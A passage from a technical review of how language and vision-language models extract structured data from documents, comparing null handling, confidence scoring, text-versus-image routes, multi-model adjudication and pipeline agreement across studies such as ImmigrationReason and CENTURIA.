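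"N/A" worked less well when a document had some items but fewer than the required minimum. With an enforced minimum of three or five, 90.1% of lists contained more items than the document did, and allowing "N/A" reduced this to 51.0%. Most of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind, such as an email's sign-off listed as a request, so they were misreadings rather than fabrications. Validation with retry made the problem worse: when Qwen3.5-9B returned lists shorter than a minimum stated in the prompt, Barali and Paudel sent back the validation error, and the share with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%.

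### Hunter and Mapper

If allowing null doesn't reliably stop fabrication, a firm needs some way to tell which filled fields to distrust. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) describes ExtractConf, a system that runs the same model on each document with two prompts. The Hunter prompt requests a value for each field in the schema. The Mapper prompt has the model scan the whole document and list the values it finds for the target fields, without requiring it to fill any of them.

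On the invoice without a due date, Hunter may well return 2 April 2026 because it has a slot for the due date. Mapper has no such slot, so it probably lists only the total and the issue date. A value that only Hunter returns is therefore suspect, but it may still be correct, since Mapper tends to miss values in small print or odd places. The two prompts can also agree on a wrong value, since the same model may misread the total as 1,430.00 under both.

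For this reason ExtractConf doesn't reject every value that Mapper missed. It computes 40 signals for each field, and a classifier trained on fields with known answers combines the signals into one confidence score. Fourteen of the signals come from token probabilities. For each prompt, they include the average and lowest log-probability of the output tokens and a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives. Other signals record whether the two values match, whether each value appears in a separate transcription of the page, the transcription software's confidence score there, how sharp the image is, and how far apart the two values are on the page. No signal directly marks a field that Mapper left out, but the classifier can handle missing inputs.

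Kumar ran GPT-4o, by now an old model, on 1,339 fields from DocILE, a collection of business invoices. Of these, 1,072 were for training and 267 for testing. GPT-4o got 73.4% of the fields right. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence score | AUC |
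|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 |
| The model's own rating from 0 to 100 | 0.692 |
| Agreement among five Hunter runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier, match between Hunter and Mapper only | 0.828 |
| Classifier, token probabilities only | 0.880 |
| Classifier, transcription signals only | 0.896 |
| Classifier, everything except Mapper | 0.911 |
| Classifier, all 40 signals | 0.928 |

The three baselines at the top used no labelled examples, and training accounts for much of the gap. With token probabilities alone, the score rose from 0.705 to 0.880 when a classifier learned from several statistics instead of one average. Adding Mapper raised it by the last 0.017, which could be due to chance because the test set has only about 71 wrong values.

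Two of the headline results don't fit the data. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts the top 80% of values. But only 73.4% of the test values were correct, so even a perfect confidence score could reach no more than 92% at that coverage. The abstract attributes the 99.1% to the "top confidence band", which may be a smaller group. Kumar's main measure, the average error rate among accepted values over all levels of coverage, was 0.145 for average log-probability and 0.043 for the full system. By the standard definition of this measure, a score with an AUC of 0.928 on these fields couldn't get below about 0.053.

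The test on a second collection is easier to interpret. Without retraining, ExtractConf scored 828 fields from CORD, a set of shop receipts, with an AUC of 0.858. On CORD, 88.6% of GPT-4o's values were correct, compared with 95.4% of the values ExtractConf accepted. Together with the other published scores, this implies that ExtractConf accepted about 81% of all values (its coverage) and about a third of the incorrect ones (its false acceptance rate). The remaining values, including roughly two thirds of the errors, would have gone to a person.

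Neither test gives separate results for fields that were absent from the document and fields that GPT-4o misread. The argument for using two prompts is mainly about absent fields, so the results are much better evidence for the combined score than for that argument. The strongest signals came from the transcription, which suggests that many of the errors were misreadings.

### Constrained decoding and the answer "None"

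A schema that permits null may also change how often a model uses it. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, studied this in tool calling, where a model picks the program, or tool, that suits a user's request or answers "None" if none does. This is a choice from a closed list rather than extraction, but "None" has the same role as null. Each of 200 requests appeared twice, once with the right tool among ten candidates and once without it. Three small Qwen3 models, working in English and Korean, answered either freely or under a grammar that allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

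| Model and language | Correct "None", free → constrained | Correct tool, free → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% → 35.5% | 26.0% → 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% → 63.5% | 18.5% → 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% → 50.5% | 33.8% → 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% → 48.5% | 30.9% → 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% → 48.2% | 12.9% → 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% → 59.7% | 6.0% → 68.7% |

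Constrained decoding helped every model find the right tool, but in four of the six rows it clearly reduced correct refusals. A grammar also determines where the answer stops, so Lee ran a third condition that cut unconstrained answers off after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, the cut-off lowered correct refusals by 20.0 points and the grammar restored 19.5. The grammar mainly made answers readable. Of the 698 refusals it turned from wrong to right, 545 had previously contained no readable answer.

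The losses probably arise in the same way as the quoted "1,480.00" in the invoice example, so they need not contradict the proof that masking can't lower the probability of a permitted correct answer. Without the grammar, the model can begin with other words and reach "None" afterwards, and Lee's scoring accepts that answer. The grammar forbids that beginning, and the most probable permitted token may then start a tool's name. In an exploratory analysis that supports this explanation, the loss hardly varied until the grammar forbade tokens holding about 48% of the first-token probability, then grew steeply. This is some evidence for logging $Z_t$, the total probability of the permitted tokens, although the models were very small and their developers don't document the prompt format used.

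### Rules about the subject matter

A schema can require text in a field but can't check whether the text makes sense. Serdiukov, Dragvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Verified Extraction of the Research Data Using LLM*, extracted DNA probes from biology papers. A probe is a short DNA sequence, written as a string of letters, that binds to a matching one. The model couldn't handle one full schema, so the researchers first had it list every sequence using schemas of fewer than five fields. They then gave it the whole article again in a separate chat for each sequence and asked narrow questions about the sequence's role and the experiment, each with its own small schema.

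The team compared nine models on ten real articles and an artificial one with 100 probes. GLM, Gemini and Qwen3 found many correct probes and hallucinated few. DeepSeek and DeepSeek-R1 found more of the real probes but also produced many false sequences, most of them close to real ones. GPT-4o produced few false sequences but also substantially fewer correct ones. By this report's definitions, most of the errors were misreadings, because the models had dropped letters or misinterpreted notation such as a repeated block in brackets. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy but had no measurable effect on the hallucination rate.

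Each record from the finished system, which uses Qwen3, then had to pass three checks. It had to match the schema, its sequence could contain only permitted characters and patterns, and at least 90% of the sequence had to appear in the article. Of about 1,500 sequences, 210 passed the schema and pattern checks and 208 passed all three. The published counts don't separate the schema check from the pattern check. But the system already enforced its schemas during generation, and a schema that requires only text accepts even nonsense letters as a probe sequence, so the pattern check probably caused most of the rejections.

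Serdiukov and colleagues conclude from these numbers that models produce either correct sequences or complete nonsense, which conflicts with their finding that most false sequences resembled real ones. The pattern rules may have rejected many real probes in garbled notation. Serdiukov and colleagues also suggest that matching rejected strings back to the article could recover enough to raise the share of probes extracted to about 82%. The 90% threshold has the opposite weakness. If it counts letters, it accepts a 20-letter probe with two wrong letters, even though that is a different probe.

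The firm could write similar rules for its invoices. Requiring the line items and tax to add up to the total would catch 1,430.00. Requiring the due date to fall after the issue date would not catch 2 April 2026, but a search for that date on the page would. The same search would reject a correct due date that the model had worked out from "payment within 30 days". It would also accept the issue date if the model put it in the due-date field. In the list experiment, when the prompt stated a minimum, 46.6% of the extra entries would have passed such a search.

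### Null for values that are there

Offering null loses data if the model also uses it for values it could have extracted. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true-or-false logic questions that supplied all the facts needed to answer them. Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Adding a random word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect.

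When the "Unknown" option was removed, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abandoned. Guessing would give 50%, so they may have been able to solve only about a third of them. On multiple-choice questions with four answers, "Unknown" made little difference. These results don't come from extraction tasks, but they are a reason to test an "unclear" option on yes-or-no fields before relying on it.

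In extraction, Barali and Paudel measured both errors, overlong lists and missed items, on the same documents. When they told the models that a shorter list was acceptable, the share of overlong lists fell to slightly below its level when no minimum was set. But the share of real items that the models missed rose from 17.0% to 24.3%.

Earlier models often had high rates of both errors. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that false data were more likely when a trial report lacked the requested information. *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* put 11 questions to each of 33 papers, and human reviewers found no relevant information for 26% of the 363 combinations. Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, answered all but one of the combinations, so it filled nearly every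 field that should have been blank. GPT-4 Turbo filled more than half of the fields that should have been blank (15% of all combinations) and left blank more than a quarter of those that should have been filled (21% of all combinations).

The most detailed recent figures come from *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), which tested four VLMs on 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Each model read every prescription three times. Annotators had marked each field as clear, hard to read but recoverable, or absent.

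| Model | Absent fields filled | Clear fields left blank | Hard fields left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7.4% | 11.3% | 22.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.7% | 14.2% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1% | 11.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.7% | 10.5% | 19.9% |

A model can leave more absent fields blank without missing more values. Over all the fields that had a value, GPT-5.6 left slightly fewer blank than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and it filled fewer than half as many absent ones. Somil and colleagues see a trade-off because the two models that attempted the most hard fields also filled the most absent ones. That is true of the hard fields, but there were only 1,740 of them, compared with 19,665 clear ones.

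The prescription schema also includes each medicine's active ingredient, a field that allowing null wouldn't fix on its own. Doctors rarely write the ingredient down, so the model has to infer it from the brand name. Wrong ingredients made up most of the fabrications in the benchmark's most dangerous category. A pharmacy could extract only the brand name and look up the ingredient in a drug database.

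## Reading a document as text and as an image: 12,375 immigration appeals

ExtractConf gives the model the same page under both prompts, so both can produce the same misreading. A firm can instead extract the values once from the document's text and once from its image, then accept those that match. This helps only if the two methods tend to make different errors.

### How each route goes wrong

On the text route, optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the page into characters, and the extraction model can't recover what the OCR loses. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) describes split and merged words, and pages on which the software read straight across two columns and mixed up their lines. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) points out that a value on a form is often linked to its field name only by its position on the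 page, which plain text doesn't record. Anvari compared five small open-weight models on clean text and on the output of three OCR programs. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the model that did best on clean text was no longer the best on OCR text.

A VLM uses the layout but can misread characters. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error from each route, both in business documents. A model given the image returned the part number "KL-840I" as "KL-8401", and a model given the text returned a quantity of 12 from a neighbouring row instead of the correct 3.

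VLMs also sometimes replace the text on the page with more plausible text. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) scrambled the letters inside about 7% of the words on 500 English pages and sorted each system's errors on those words by type. Two traditional OCR programs and Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original word. Restorations made up 27% of the errors for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for olmOCR-2, a VLM trained specifically for transcription. The test mostly altered ordinary words, so it doesn't show how often a VLM would change a digit.

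Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested VLMs and traditional programs on 175 scanned pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The best VLM had a median character error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for the best traditional program. But VLMs also added or substituted fluent text that the image did not support, although they were instructed not to invent missing text. Gardella and colleagues consider names and dates especially vulnerable because they are hard to infer from the surrounding words. A wrong year hardly changes the character error rate, but it makes an extracted date useless. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, also found unsupported text when VLMs transcribed printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic.

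The text route therefore avoids this kind of guessing only if traditional OCR produces the text. If a VLM transcribes the document, its errors carry over to the text route.

### The two routes under the same schema

Three 2026 studies compared the routes while keeping the schema fixed. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy*, used 750 synthetic bank cheques. Shen and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024, on about 1,000 supply-chain and finance documents. Schubert and Bießmann, in *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, extracted courses and grades from 100 university transcripts. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

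| Study and model | Text route | Image route |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 0.917 | 0.909 |
| Shen and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| Shen and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus | 0.701 | 0.501 |
| Schubert and Bießmann, best system on each route | 0.509 | 0.509 |

Neither route is clearly better. On the cheques, the text route had the higher F1, but the image route got all four fields right on more cheques (45.4% against 40.7%). The routes tied on university transcripts, but the text route needed a model with 235 billion parameters to match a VLM with 32 billion. It also needed MinerU, an OCR program that preserves table cells, and did much worse with most other OCR programs. In *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that images generally worked better than converted text on three sets of invoices.

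Average scores don't show whether the routes make the same errors, which matters more for an agreement check. On the cheques, GPT-4.1's precision on dates was 0.65 from images and 0.63 from text, and recall was close to 1 on both routes. Patel and colleagues attribute the low precision to the model returning every string that looks like a date, and five changes to the prompt barely helped. This error comes from how the model interprets the field, so a second route is likely to repeat it.

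Results from question answering suggest that other errors overlap less. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller models on questions about documents. Exactly one of the two routes, text or image, gave the right answer on 19% to 25% of questions, depending on the model and the documents. Some of this disagreement may not come from reading errors. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) posed exam and mathematics questions as text, as an image and as a mixture, and kept only those that the model could transcribe perfectly. The most consistent of 15 models, GPT-5-mini, gave the same answer in all three forms only 90.7% of the time.

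### Two extractions from every decision

*ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) describes the largest use of this method in extraction, a dataset of US immigration decisions. The Administrative Appeals Office reviews visa petitions that an immigration officer has denied. The dataset covers 12,375 of the office's decisions from 2005 to 2026, all on work-related visas. Of these, 6,051 are older scans and 6,324 are newer PDFs with embedded text.

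The schema has fields for the visa category, the type of filing, the final orders, the citations and the office's finding on each legal criterion. The office may find a criterion "met" or "not met", reserve the question, treat it as waived or not address it. The last three options account for about a quarter of the 45,290 findings and would not fit a schema with only "met" and "not met".

Claude Sonnet 4.6 first transcribed the decisions. It then extracted one record from each PDF and, separately, another from its transcript. If the two records differed on any of five key fields, Claude Opus 4.7 decided between them. Afsharrad also ran the extraction on text from an older OCR process, which allows three comparisons.

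| Field | PDF and new text | PDF and old text | Old and new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of filing | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Visa category | 97.6% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Final orders | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Whether the office agreed with the officer | 91.3% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Legal issues discussed | 83–85% | 83–85% | 83–85% |
| All five | 72.5% | 71.0% | 73.2% |

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The office dismissed or rejected 84% of the cases, so two systems that assigned outcomes at random, in the same proportions as the dataset, would agree on 71% of cases.

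Agreement on all five fields is much lower than on any one of them because the disagreements mostly fall on different decisions. If disagreements were independent across fields, agreement on all five would be about 0.998 × 0.976 × 0.972 × 0.913 × 0.84, or 73%, almost exactly what Afsharrad found. If a few illegible scans had caused most of the disagreements, the same decisions would have differed on several fields at once. Afsharrad attributes the low agreement on legal issues to real ambiguity about which issues a decision addresses in substance.

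All five fields have closed lists of options. The comparison doesn't cover the roughly 9,000 verbatim criticisms of officers or the more than 150,000 citations, where an invented value would be harder to notice. A text search could test whether each quotation appears in its decision, but Afsharrad doesn't report one.

### How independent the two passes were

Sonnet transcribed the documents and performed both extractions, so the two passes had a lot in common, although Afsharrad describes them as using independent modalities. If Sonnet misread a blurred date while transcribing, it could easily misread it again in the PDF.

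The experiment compared text with text plus images, because the PDF pass supplied both. According to *PDF support*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, the system turns each page of a PDF into an image and supplies the page's extracted text alongside it. This includes PDFs sent through the Files API, which Afsharrad used. For the 6,324 newer decisions, the PDF pass would have had the embedded text as well as the image. Many of the older scans probably also had some stored text, since the old OCR text came from PyMuPDF, a program usually used to read the text inside a PDF.

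The paper is also unclear about how much of the text came from a VLM. According to one part, Sonnet transcribed every decision. According to another, it transcribed only the older scans and any newer files of poor quality, and the rest kept their embedded text. If the second account is right, both passes used much the same text for about half of the decisions.

Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 draws each token at random according to the model's own probabilities. Afsharrad argues that this makes the passes independent, but only the random draws are independent, because both passes share the same model biases. In the earlier invoice example, the model assigned 60% probability to the wrong total, 1430.00, and 40% to the right one, 1480.00. Two random draws would agree 52% of the time, and both would be wrong in 69% of those cases. They would disagree the other 48% of the time, even though the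 input was identical.

Measuring how much disagreement came from switching between text and PDF requires knowing how often two passes over the same input disagree. Afsharrad doesn't report this, but the comparison of the old and new text is a close substitute. The two text versions agreed on all five fields in 73.2% of decisions, and the PDF and the new text agreed in 72.5%. Switching between text and PDF therefore caused hardly more disagreement than switching between two versions of the text.

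Better transcription made little difference either, raising agreement with the PDF pass by only 1.5 percentage points. The new text had 66,690 footnote markers, up from 20,086 in the old text, and one kind of garbled token fell from 8,369 occurrences to 7. Most of the disagreement probably came from random sampling and from fields that leave room for judgement.

The higher counts are also weaker evidence of accurate transcription than they seem. Citations of federal regulations rose from 75,253 to 112,587, and most of the extra ones are probably real, since the old text had cut some documents short. But a few legal authorities recur so often in these decisions that a model could easily fill them in from memory, and the counts would include those citations along with the ones it read.

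### Adjudication by a third model

The two passes differed on at least one key field in 3,401 records, or 27.5%. For each of these, Opus 4.7 received the source text, both values for every disputed field and labels showing which pass had produced which value. It then produced the whole record again. It chose each pass about equally often, but in 10.1% of these records, about 340, it gave a value that neither pass had produced and that a vote between them could not have selected.

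If Opus was always right, each pass was wrong on a key field in about 55% of the disputed records, or 15% of all decisions. This is a lower limit because it excludes errors that the two passes shared. But there is no answer key to check how often Opus was right. On an ambiguous field, a new value from Opus may be a third defensible answer rather than a correction.

The setup also put the PDF pass at a disadvantage. The prompt adds the conflicting values to the source text, so Opus apparently worked from the transcription without the page image. If the transcription had a wrong date and the PDF pass had the right one, the text given to Opus would support the wrong date. A firm that wants a third model to settle such conflicts should also give it the page image.

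The passes agreed on the other 8,971 paired records, so these skipped adjudication, and Afsharrad didn't score the agreed values against an answer key. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) did such scoring and measured 98.7% precision for fields on which four pipelines agreed.

### No errors in 500 records

The only outside evidence of accuracy is a review by immigration-law experts, who checked 500 records and judged all of them "correct and reasonable". Zero errors in a sample doesn't mean zero errors in the dataset. Suppose a share $p$ of all records contains an error. A random sample of 500 then contains no faulty record with probability $(1-p)^{500}$. The highest value of $p$ that would still produce such a clean sample at least 5% of the time solves

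$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006$$

With 95% confidence, at most about 0.6% of the records would contain an error, or roughly 74 of the 12,375. This assumes a simple random sample and reviewers who notice every error.

The actual sample was stratified: Afsharrad grouped the decisions by visa category, period, outcome and the model's stated confidence, and drew from each group. The limit barely changes if the draws were proportional to group size, but it can be much higher if they favoured rare groups. Suppose the sample had 125 records from each of four outcomes: sustained, remanded, dismissed and other. Dismissed cases make up 84% of the dataset, but only 125 of them would have been checked, which allows an error rate of up to 2.4% among them and about 2% overall. Afsharrad doesn't give the sizes of the groups.

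The reviewers also saw the model's answers, because they compared each finished record with the source text instead of filling in the schema themselves and comparing the results afterwards. People who start from a plausible answer tend to accept it, and they can easily miss what the record leaves out. If reviewers notice only half of the faulty records, the limit for a random sample doubles to 1.2%. If the source text was the transcription, they also could not have noticed transcription errors.

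The standard of "correct and reasonable" probably matters even more. The passes disagreed about the legal issues in roughly one decision in six, and if those decisions are truly ambiguous, as Afsharrad believes, a reviewer could have found either answer reasonable. The review is good evidence that obvious errors are rare in the final records, but much weaker evidence that an expert working without the model's answers would have reached the same answers.

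### When the document contradicts itself

Two routes can also return different values without either one fabricating or misreading anything, because the document itself is inconsistent. Suppose the text of a trial report gives the number of patients who completed treatment as 48, but the flow diagram shows 46. Extraction from a transcription that omits the diagram gives 48, while a VLM that looks at the diagram may return 46.

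Such conflicts occur in real papers. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collects 31 manuscripts in which peer reviewers had found a figure or table that contradicted the text. In one, the third of three setups takes text as input according to the caption, but the diagram shows a photograph as its input. Six models reviewed each manuscript without being told that it contained a contradiction.

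In 20 of the manuscripts, the evidence for the contradiction was visible only in the figure. For these manuscripts, the models diagnosed the contradiction in none of 120 reviews when they had only the text, and in 1.7% when they had the rendered pages. The rate rose to 15.8% when the prompt also named the figure, without saying that anything was wrong with it. These rates are probably too high, because other models graded the reviews. In a related run, two of the researchers checked 19 reviews that the graders had accepted, and both confirmed only 10.

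The result is a problem for adjudication, although the task was reviewing rather than extraction. A text-only adjudicator can't detect a conflict that is visible only in a figure, and even a model given the page images will probably miss it unless something directs it to the right place. A disagreement between a text route and an image route could do that, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

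The prompt for Opus 4.7 would hide such a conflict, because it asks for the one correct value of each disputed field. For the trial report, a better schema would have separate fields for the number in the text and the number in the diagram. The database would then contain both 48 and 46, and a person could ask the trial investigators which is right.

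## Accepting only what four pipelines agree on: handwritten pottery records

The immigration dataset had no answer key, so there was no way to measure how often agreed values were wrong. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* provides an answer key for CENTURIA, a dataset of 507 scanned pottery records from Carnuntum, a Roman town in present-day Austria. The records come from excavations and surveys between 1976 and 2017. Each has a technical drawing of a sherd with handwritten notes scattered around it, mostly in abbreviated German. The archive holds about 70,000 such records, which can't be searched until someone types them up.

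### Two transcribers and two extractors

The researchers used 57 records for fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and 450 for testing. Two open VLMs transcribe each scan: olmOCR2, with 7 billion parameters, and LightOnOCR, with 1 billion. An extractor then sorts the transcription into 17 fields, such as vessel form, find number and rim diameter. The extractor is either a script of search patterns and word lists or the language model Qwen3-8B, whose prompt describes the fields, gives eight examples and allows null. Pairing each transcriber with each extractor gives four pipelines.

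Without fine-tuning, only 31% of the field values appeared correctly in olmOCR2's transcriptions and 22% in LightOnOCR's. The abbreviation "f/ox GK", for a kind of coarse pottery, came out as "florak". Fine-tuning raised the share of correct values to 92% for olmOCR2 and 89% for LightOnOCR. Annotators took 70 seconds on average to correct a draft transcription, so the 57 training records represent about an hour of correction, plus the time for drawing boxes around the text and checking the fields.

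| Transcription | Fields correct, script | Fields correct, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LightOnOCR, fine-tuned | 88.30% | 87.47% |
| olmOCR2, fine-tuned | 91.73% | 90.76% |
| Answer key's own transcription | 99.53% | 96.76% |

The last row shows that most errors came from the transcriptions rather than the extractors. All these figures exclude fields that are blank in the answer key, so they measure misreadings and omissions but not values invented for empty fields.

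### One faded record in four versions

The paper shows how all four pipelines handled one record. The record is a hard case because its scan is one of two in the dataset that the researchers class as degraded. All four pipelines got the project, the ware and the publication reference right. Their results for the other fields are below, with commas as decimal points.

| Field | On the record | olmOCR2, script | olmOCR2, Qwen3-8B | LightOnOCR, script | LightOnOCR, Qwen3-8B |
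|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Car. | Carn. | Carn. | Carn. | Carn. |
| Find number | A 14/2 | A 14/2 | A 14/2 | null | A 14 / 2 |
| Radius | 4,3 (7%) | 43 | 43 | 4,3 | 4,3 |
| Height | 1,6 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

LightOnOCR put spaces around the slash in the find number. This broke the script's search pattern, and the version with spaces also counted as wrong. The pipelines disagree on the radius, which should send the record to a person, but all four give the height as ten times its true value, so nothing would draw that person's attention to it. They also agree on the wrong abbreviation for the site, which is harmless because "Car." and "Carn." both stand for Carnuntum.

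### What the agreement check accepts

The paper's main text reports that 98.7% of the values on which all four pipelines agree are correct, but not how many such values there are. The appendix gives the counts, which cover all 7,650 combinations of a test record and a field.

| Result | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All four return the same value | 2,524 | 98.7% |
| Three of four agree | 92 | 55.9% |
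| Two against two, settled by a rule | 114 | 43.0% |
| Unresolved, sent to a person | 271 | |
| All four correctly return null | 4,649 | |

Excluding correct nulls, the pipelines agreed on 2,524 of 3,001 values (84% coverage). About 33 of the agreed values were wrong.

All four pipelines returned the same answer for each of these 2,524 values, so each pipeline alone is also 98.7% correct on them. The seven-point difference from the best pipeline's 91.73% therefore doesn't mean that agreement improved the extraction. The check selected the values that were easy to read, and a person still has to deal with the others.

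The researchers also tried a looser rule, which accepts a value if three pipelines agree and settles two-against-two splits according to the field. For example, if the transcribers read a rim diameter as 11 and 16, the rule uses olmOCR2's reading. The rule accepts a whole record if no conflicts remain. It accepted 254 of the 450 records (56.4%), and 95.5% of the values in them were correct. This figure, too, covers only the easier records, since each of the other 196 had at least one conflict that the rule could not settle.

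The 95.5% also applies to individual values, and a record has six or seven of them on average. The 254 accepted records therefore contain roughly 75 wrong values. If these were spread randomly, about a quarter of the accepted records would have at least one. The paper doesn't report how many accepted records are free of errors, which an archive would need to know before filing whole records without reading them.

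On these numbers, the looser rule saves too little checking to justify the errors it accepts. Over the whole test set, it accepts 206 more values than strict agreement does, and about 106 of them are wrong. An archive that required unanimity would have to check those 206 values as well, 477 in total instead of 271, but it would find those errors.

### Blanks that become wrong values

When a garbled word matches none of its patterns, the script leaves the field blank, while Qwen3-8B often picks the nearest allowed term. Qwen3-8B's prompt prohibits guessing but permits clear variants of the allowed terms, leaving the model to determine which variants are clear.

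The difference was largest for surface treatment, a field with short abbreviations such as "Üz" for a coating. With LightOnOCR's transcriptions, the script omitted about 41% of these values, while Qwen3-8B got about 37% wrong. These counts assume a total of 54 records, which fits the published percentages.

| Extractor | Correct | Omitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 22 | 22 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19 | 15 | 20 |

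The wrong terms are misreadings of real words on the record, but unlike blanks, they look like any other entry in the database.

Using two kinds of extractor helps here because a blank from one and a term from the other count as a disagreement. The looser rule loses some of this benefit because one of its tie-breaks takes the language model's value where the script has omitted a word, which is just when the model is likely to have picked the nearest term. This may partly explain why only 43.0% of the settled ties were right, though the paper doesn't give results for each tie-break.

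### How much the pipelines have in common

The four pipelines share only two transcriptions, one from olmOCR2 and one from LightOnOCR, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent readings. If olmOCR2 drops a decimal point, both of its extractors receive the wrong number, and the check can catch the error only if LightOnOCR transcribes the number differently.

LightOnOCR often fails in the same places as olmOCR2. The paper reports that the two transcribers shared 60% of the errors under the script and 71% under Qwen3-8B. According to the appendix, these are the errors that occurred with both transcribers, as a share of those that occurred with either (356 of 592 and 494 of 696). LightOnOCR made most of the unshared errors, so the shared errors are a larger fraction of olmOCR2's total. Under the script, LightOnOCR also failed on 356 of olmOCR2's 410 errors (87%).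 If the errors were unrelated, that share would be close to LightOnOCR's usual error rate, which is nearer 12%.

Pipelines can fail in the same place but return different wrong values, and the paper doesn't report how often the values matched. Only about 33 unanimous values were wrong, far fewer than the 356 shared errors. So for many of the shared errors, the pipelines probably either returned different wrong values or made the errors in leftover text outside the 17 fields.

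The models also have a common background. The researchers fine-tuned both transcribers on the same 57 records. olmOCR2 is built on one Qwen model, the part of LightOnOCR that generates text comes from another, and the language-model extractor is a third. In the scrambled-word test by Lee and colleagues, LightOnOCR without this fine-tuning restored the ordinary word in 54% of its errors, the second-highest rate among 15 systems, after olmOCR2. Both therefore tended to err towards familiar words, though fine-tuning on pottery records may have changed that.

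The answer key isn't fully independent either. The researchers produced its field values by running the same script on the corrected transcriptions. A specialist on the site then checked the values and changed 3.75% of the records. If the specialist overlooked a faulty rule, its errors are in both the key and two of the pipelines, and they count as correct. The key's transcriptions started as drafts from a tool based on olmOCR2. Annotators had to correct all 507, so they evidently read them with some care, but any plausible wrong digit they missed would count in olmOCR2's favour. The researchers warn that agreement may overstate reliability because of the shared training data and shared rules.

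### When all four return nothing

The 4,649 correct nulls match the answer key. The rest of the archive has no key, so nobody could tell a correct null there from a value that all four pipelines missed. Such misses are likely for rare terms like "Üz", which both transcribers consistently failed to read.

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, measured this problem in company filings. Four open-weight models read the same selected passages from 15,600 annual reports and looked for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two stronger models then read 420 of the filings in full. Of the 140 filings in which all four models had found a limit, 138 contained one. But an estimated 5% of the filings in which all four had found nothing also contained a limit, and these missed filings made up about one in eight of all filings with a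 limit.

All 16 misses in the sample came from rules the four models shared. In one filing, every model correctly extracted a limit from a sentence that ran across a page break. Their supporting quotations left out the page number and header that interrupted the sentence, so a program that searched for the exact quotation rejected all four, and adding a fifth model under the same rule would not have helped.

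### Trading precision for coverage

Any such filter can accept more values by becoming less strict. The average precision largely hides how much less accurate the extra values are, because they are few compared with the easy ones already accepted. The last column below is more informative because it covers the extra values alone.

| Filter | Strict: accepted, correct | Looser: accepted, correct | Correct among the extra |
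|---|---|---|---|
| CENTURIA values, four pipelines | 84%, 98.7% | 91%, 95% | 49% |
| Olympiad mathematics, four models | 53.4%, 92.5% | 71.8%, 88.8% | 78% |
| Land-record pages, one model's confidence | 52.8%, 99.3% | 70.2%, 98.7% | 97% |

The mathematics results come from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which compared unanimity with three-quarters agreement among models from different families. The land records are the closer comparison. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a single 3-billion-parameter model without voting. Their system accepts a page only if the model gave every token in the extracted values a probability of at least 0.99. The looser setting lowers this threshold to 0.965.

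This did better than CENTURIA's voting even under a stricter standard, which counts a page as correct only if every field is right. But each page has just one record number and a list of plot numbers to read, and the model had about 41,000 training pages for this task instead of 57 records. The filter's reliability also varied, and in 5 of the 15 test villages fewer than 99% of the pages it accepted were correct. It passed only 0.6% of full records, because their long passages about the owners almost never reached the threshold.

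CENTURIA includes no large commercial model, so it is unclear whether one would have made the fine-tuning unnecessary. Fine-tuning was still needed on the land records, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79% and 81% on the two tasks that Munim and colleagues tested, while their small models scored 95% and 97%.

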